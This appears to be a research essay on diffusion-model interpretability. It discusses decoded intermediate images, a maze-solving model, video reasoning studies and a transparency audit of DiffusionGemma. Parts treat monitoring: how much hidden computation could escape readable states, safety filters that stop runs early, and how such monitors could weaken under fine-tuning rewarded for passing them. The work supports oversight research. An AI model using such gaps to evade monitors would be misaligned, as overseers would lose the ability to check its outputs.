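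With four components, the swap succeeded in 56.2 percent of cases when the activation reader chose them, 32.5 percent when the vision-language model did, and 7.5 percent when the choice was random. With 32 components, the figures were 86.3, 60.0 and 12.5 percent. These are averages over five attributes with 16 pairs each, so the results for single attributes are rough. For the main subject, the two readers did equally well with 4, 8 and 16 components. For the style of rendering, the activation reader reached 50 percent with four components and the vision-language model 6 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that an early predicted image gives some idea of its subject but hardly shows whether it will be an oil painting or a watercolour.

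### Present is not the same as accessible

With a deterministic sampler, the noisy state always contains the information needed to produce the finished image, given the prompt and the noise level, because running the remaining steps recovers every detail. The network computes its activations from these same inputs, so the activations can't add anything about the finished image that the inputs lack. A study that decodes the layout at the first step therefore shows that the layout is accessible to that kind of decoder, which depends on how much work is left for the decoder to do.

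The size of the decoder therefore affects the conclusion. The linear probes of Chen and colleagues do almost no computation, so their success at step 5 means the network has already made the object's outline explicit. The decoder of Yamamoto and colleagues adds 197 million trained parameters to the language model it builds on. It can answer a far wider range of questions, but it may also do some of the remaining computation itself, as a consistency model does, so its answers are weaker evidence of what the denoiser has computed by step 6.

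The same distinction applies to the predicted clean image, which can contain information that people cannot see. For the pixel that ends at black or white, the prediction is x̂0 = tanh(x_t/σ²). At the high noise level σ = 10, a state of 2 gives a prediction of 0.02 and a state of −2 gives −0.02. On the usual 0–255 scale these are greys of 130 and 125, which most people would call mid-grey. But the deterministic sampler takes the first to white and the second to black. A classifier trained on such greys could therefore predict the final colour perfectly by learning whether the value lies above or below the middle.

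Real images may behave somewhat similarly. In Wang and Vastola's solution for Gaussian data, the predicted image faintly contains every feature of the finished image from the start. A trained probe could amplify the faint differences between predictions if the network's errors didn't obscure them. So a blur that looks the same for every starting noise may still contain the layout.

Research on language models includes the kind of comparison missing here. *What do your logits know?*, a paper from Apple, trained probes on both the tuned lens's scores and the hidden vectors. Including a few more tokens showed that most of the information that had seemed lost was in the readout.

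The equivalent experiment for diffusion would retrain Yamamoto and colleagues' reader on the same questions, once with predicted clean latents in place of activations and once with prompts alone. If the reader trained on predicted latents matched the original, the early image would contain the same information, but in a form that people and untrained models cannot read. If it did much worse, the activations would contain information in a more accessible form than the network's output does. Training one reader took about nine days on a single GPU, so the experiment is feasible.

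## Does a readable sequence of images explain how the image was made?

A readable sequence of images shows which states a computation passed through, but not how the network got from one state to the next. Each new image comes from a full run of the network, and the sequence doesn't show what happens inside that run.

There is a serious argument that a readable sequence of images does explain how the image was made. A standard image diffusion model has no memory between steps except the state it passes on. If that state is a picture, anything one step contributes to the next must be in the picture, and someone who looks at every picture has seen everything that passed between steps. The argument works best for a model whose states contain no noise and that operates directly on pixels, because no image decoder can distort the view.

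### A maze solver built to be watched

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, built a model that meets these conditions. It is a transformer with about 20 million parameters that takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a maze and returns the same picture with the solution marked in red. It starts from the unsolved maze instead of noise, and its training states are blends of the two pictures:

x_t = (1 − t) maze + t solution

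The network learns to predict the velocity, solution minus maze, from x_t and t. To solve a new maze, the sampler starts at t = 0 and normally takes ten equal steps, adding a tenth of the predicted velocity at each step. The same maze always produces the same sequence of pictures. Medeiros calls these states "interpretable in principle" and describes them as the model's "thought in progress".

Medeiros ran the model on 20 mazes, with 50 steps each, and measured what fraction of the correct path was present in each intermediate state. The fraction was zero up to t = 0.68, 24.8 percent at 0.70 and 99.6 percent at 0.72. The jump came at the same time in all 20 mazes, and the start, middle and end of each path appeared together. Medeiros compares this to a human "eureka" moment after a long period of hidden work, and concludes that the model perceives the solution as a whole rather than searching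 for it step by step.

A steady fade would produce the same numbers. A path pixel changes from white to red, so its red value stays at 1 while green and blue fall from 1 to 0. If the network predicts the right velocity from the start, green and blue equal 1 − t, which is 0.32 at t = 0.68, 0.30 at 0.70 and 0.28 at 0.72. The paper doesn't specify how red a pixel must be to count as part of the path. If green and blue had to be below 0.30, no path pixel would count at t = 0.68, small errors would determine which ones counted at 0.70, and nearly all would count at 0.72. All mazes would cross the cutoff together because the fade doesn't depend on the maze.

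Two other observations in the paper favour the fade. Medeiros describes faint pink along the whole path during the first three of ten steps, when the measured fraction is still zero. The number of steps also hardly matters, since the overlap (IoU) with the correct path was 0.969 with five steps and 0.973 with 100. With 50 steps, the supposed hidden work takes up 34 runs of the network, most of which can't be necessary if five steps do almost as well.

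The network probably does the hard part of the computation during the first run, inside its eight transformer blocks, before the picture has changed. In training, the picture at every t above zero already contains the solution as a pink tint, so the network can find the path from the color. It has to work out the path from the walls only at t = 0. The parts of the path appear simultaneously, but this doesn't rule out a search inside the blocks, because the network outputs the whole picture at once. The path would appear this way even if the blocks had traced it outwards from the entrance.

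Two quick tests could check this explanation. One is to display x_t + (1 − t) × velocity, the counterpart of the predicted clean image, at t = 0. If the whole path already appears, the solution needed no incubation. The other is to give the network an unsolved maze with its time input set to t = 0.5. If it draws no path, it normally relies on the tint at that point. Medeiros reports no interventions and leaves studying the network's activations to future work.

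### Routes in decoded videos

Video diffusion models denoise all frames of a clip together, so the formula for x̂0 gives a predicted clean video at every step. Researchers have begun to use these predictions to study how the models solve puzzles.

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, gave the model Wan2.2-14B a picture of a grid maze and had it generate a video of an elf walking to a gift without falling into a lake. They decoded the predicted video at each step, measured how much motion occurred in each grid cell, and compared that pattern with the finished video. After 5 of 40 steps, the average cosine similarity was 0.93 on 163 four-by-four mazes. They conclude that the model commits to a route within the first few steps and then mostly refines the appearance.

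They also tested this conclusion by taking the predicted video at a chosen step, adding fresh noise at that step's level, and completing the run again. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25 percent on their measure, compared with 68 percent for runs from different starting noise. This persistence after a disturbance is better evidence of commitment to a route than a series of similar pictures. Routes could change more at earlier steps and in larger mazes.

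Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a different process in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. They worked mainly with VBVR-Wan2.2, a Wan2.2 model fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Its early predictions often showed several answers at once, such as a robot taking the upper and lower routes, or an L-shaped object in all its possible rotations. They found such overlaps in 72 percent of 200 examples they inspected by hand. In their view, the model explores several solutions in parallel and gradually discards the bad ones.

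But an average of possible videos would look the same. If half of the videos that fit a noisy state take the upper route and half take the lower, the posterior mean shows both routes at half strength, and one fades as the noise falls. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary blur and ghosting lack clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent and suit the task. They also saw more candidates in the fine-tuned model than in ordinary video models. Neither point rules out averaging, because an average of coherent videos consists of coherent candidates, and training on puzzles should make sensible candidates more probable.

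Their main intervention replaced parts of the state with noise. Replacing all frames at a single step cut the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame at every step lowered it much less. They take this as evidence that reasoning proceeds along the denoising steps rather than from frame to frame. However, replacing all frames erases everything the run has produced so far, whether or not it involved reasoning, while replacing one frame leaves the others intact, and the network can use them to repair the damage.

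A more specific experiment swapped activations between two runs with different objects. Swapping them at a single middle layer during the first denoising step was enough to change which object the model picked out. This is better evidence about where the choice is made, but it comes from inside a step, and the decoded videos don't show what happens there.

The two studies used closely related models, yet one describes early commitment and the other describes a search that narrows until roughly steps 20 to 30. Both could be right, since the tasks differ and Newman and colleagues also found later convergence on larger mazes. We can't tell from the decoded videos alone whether the model is searching or whether each video is an average over fewer and fewer possible outcomes.

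### Readable states and reconstructed processes

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variable transparency from algorithmic transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its state. It has algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to reconstruct the process that led to the output. TACIT has a good deal of variable transparency, but its images don't show how the network finds a path.

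The study is an audit of Google DeepMind's text diffusion model DiffusionGemma, which has the same basic architecture as the language model Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma fills a canvas of 256 tokens at once, starting from random tokens and revising them over as many as 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read, and one vector for each position, which nobody can read directly. The vector is an average of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), weighted by the predicted probabilities:

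S = Σ p(v) e(v)

Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The audit first calculated how much computation these vectors could hide. It used opaque serial depth, a measure from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). This is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can interpret. If the vectors count as unreadable, all 48 steps form one chain with an estimated upper bound of 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the chain breaks after every step and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. (Most runs stop after 12 to 16 steps, so the larger figure is a worst case.)

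To test whether the vectors count as readable, Engels and colleagues restricted the information in them. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model then continued with the restricted vectors. Keeping either the top eight tokens or only those with a probability above 3 percent was enough to match the original scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. On average, the model doesn't need the discarded content for such tasks.

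They then used 800 user prompts to check whether the retained tokens made sense. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold matched or resembled a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away. With the top-eight rule, many tokens fitted no category, especially in late steps, where the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

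The matching criterion is generous. A token counts as similar if it is among the 50 nearest neighbours of a final token, so up to 21 × 51 = 1,071 tokens can match at a position. Common tokens such as commas will sometimes match by chance. The retained tokens also keep their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of words doesn't show.

Engels and colleagues have more serious reservations about the algorithm. In an ordinary language model, a token can depend only on the tokens before it, but in DiffusionGemma any token on the canvas can influence any other at the next step. The order of the tokens therefore doesn't show which ones influenced which.

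In one example, Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. The model's top prediction was 9 at step 4. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which they describe as a self-correction. But 400 is a square, so 9 is correct if the endpoints count. The snapshots don't show whether the model fixed a miscount or settled on a different reading of "between".

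Some steps in a calculation do not appear in the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked a model for a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, with "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. The model sometimes wrote the 3, worked out the following terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". Engels and colleagues call the 3 causally necessary, but they infer this from the order of the predictions and report no run in which they removed the 3.

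They also say their case for treating the vectors as readable is "not airtight" and may depend on how this model was built and trained. They struggled to get the logit lens to work well on layers within a step. In a separate test, monitors could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's full responses as from Gemma 4's. However, those responses spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another, so a single canvas may be harder to monitor.

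### Discarding what the eye can't see

The same test would be harder to pass for an image model, because the state it passes between steps looks mostly like noise. In *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), for example, the decoded states at steps 5 and 10 are still dominated by noise, even though the network's attention maps already show where the objects in the prompt will go. The most readable part of the state is the predicted clean image. A test could therefore keep x̂0, discard the estimated noise ε̂, and put fresh noise z in its place:

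x_t′ = α_t x̂0 + σ_t z

The test would have to compare the new final image with the original one. Image quality wouldn't work as a measure, because a good model can turn almost any noise into a good picture of something else. Benchmark scores work for DiffusionGemma because a mathematics question has a correct answer.

In the example of the pixel that ends at black or white, the deterministic sampler with α = 1 takes any positive state to white, so the original run is certain to end there. After the replacement, the run ends at white only if x̂0 + σz is positive.

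| σ | Predicted clean pixel | Chance of still ending at white |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.245 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.553 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | nearly 100% |

Early in the run, discarding the noise removes almost everything that determines this pixel's endpoint. Features shared by many pixels are preserved much better. Suppose 100 pixels always have the same colour. At σ = 2, the network can combine the evidence from all of them, so its prediction is usually very close to −1 or 1. The fresh noise almost never changes their colour, because its average across the 100 pixels is typically within about 0.2 of zero.

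Newman and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, and their result fits the calculation. The elf's route, which extends over many pixels and frames, mostly survived when they replaced the noise. They measured only the routes, so the result doesn't show how much else in the videos changed. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) finds that the coarse part of the noise determines the image and that coarse content is decided before fine content. Keeping the coarse part of ε̂ might therefore preserve more of the endpoint, though a viewer would learn little from blurred noise.

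The restriction on DiffusionGemma was stricter than the image test by Newman and colleagues in two ways. It applied at every step, whereas they replaced the noise once per run. They also kept x̂0 at full precision, including differences too faint to see. A stricter image test would round x̂0 to remove those faint differences before adding the noise. It could also replace the noise at every step by using the sampling rule of Song and colleagues with s = σ_next, which removes the ε̂ term so that each step passes on only x̂0 and fresh noise.

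If the endpoint stayed the same even after this, the pictures would contain everything about the endpoint that has to pass between steps. We would still need to explain the computation within each step.

### Changing the prompt partway

A row of pictures can suggest when a feature appeared, but finding out when it became fixed requires an intervention. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Görgün, Sammani and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the prompt during a run. Unlike steering and component swaps, this method doesn't require access to the network's weights or activations.

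For example, they start with the prompt "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the run finish. A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished image looks old. Repeating this with different starting noises and switching times gives the probability that the concept can still enter the image at each step. Before these runs, they replace any starting noise that would produce an old person without the switch, so that they can attribute the change to the switch.

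One study tested about 800 concept descriptions on five models, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It recorded when the success rate for adding a concept during generation crossed 70 and 50 percent. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour have to enter early, after which the chance of success falls steeply. Age and gender can still change until around the middle of the run. Unlikely combinations, such as a horse in a living room, have to enter unusually early. Models trained with rectified flow, which uses straight paths between noise and image, stop responding to new concepts sooner than the other diffusion models.

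These dates are more reliable than dates read off pictures because they depend on how the finished image responds to a change. But a late switch can fail either because the run has already settled the feature or because too few steps remain for the new prompt to have an effect. The horse example suggests that the date also depends on how large a change the new prompt requires. Görgün and colleagues also tried removing a concept from the prompt partway through, but found the results less stable and harder to interpret.

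The point at which style seems to be fixed can also depend on the kind of intervention. Tinaz and colleagues changed an image's style most successfully by editing activations in the middle of the run, whereas a new prompt has to introduce a style early. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and measures of success. But the prompt experiments alone don't show that style is fixed early for every kind of intervention.

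A direct check on the pictures would compare, on the same runs, the last step at which a new prompt can change a feature with the first step at which that feature is visible in x̂0. If the feature regularly became visible only after a new prompt could no longer change it, a viewer would regularly conclude that it was fixed later than it was.

### Monitoring without an explanation

A user can stop generating a bad image partway through without knowing how the network makes it, as long as the early picture reliably predicts the finished one.

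Newman and colleagues use this to save computation. They denoise many different starting noises for five steps, score the decoded predictions, and finish only the most promising videos. With 400 network runs, they can screen 73 candidates and finish one, whereas finishing every candidate would limit them to 10.

The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by at least one of two selected videos.

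| Maze | Network runs | Every candidate finished | Early screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 120 | 61.8 | 88.2 |
| 4 × 4 | 400 | 86.8 | 98.7 |
| 10 × 10 | 400 | 9.9 | 19.7 |

The scoring program receives the positions of the elf, the goal and the obstacles, so the method suits tasks where a computer can easily check a partial answer. These budgets leave out the time needed to decode each prediction, which is about as long as 1.5 network runs.

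Safety filters can work in a similar way. The method in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decodes the predicted clean latent during the run and gives the picture to two existing checkers for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. *FlowGuard* (2026) replaces the full image decoder with a linear map, so checking takes less compute. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) uses activations instead of pictures. Its filter compares the activations with and without the prompt, which guidance computes anyway, and stops the run if a small linear classifier flags them.

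Experiments can test whether pictures or activations give the better warning. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) sets up a fair comparison for models that generate motion, where one possible fault is floating. After 20 or 40 percent of the run, a simple rule aborts any sample whose decoded estimate already shows floating. Trained readouts abort the same share of samples, using everything the estimate shows, the activations of one layer, or both. Random aborts and a perfect detector provide the lower and upper reference points. Both the estimate and the activations get a trained readout, unlike in the comparison by Yamamoto and colleagues.

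Any such monitor depends on a correlation that could weaken if developers changed the guidance strength or fine-tuned the model with rewards for passing the check. They would have to retest the monitor after each change.

Decoded pictures also help researchers decide what to test. Newman and colleagues saw that the routes in their decoded videos soon stopped changing, which gave them a reason to replace the noise and see whether the route survived. The faint pink in TACIT's first steps is a similar clue, which researchers could test with an untinted maze at t = 0.5.
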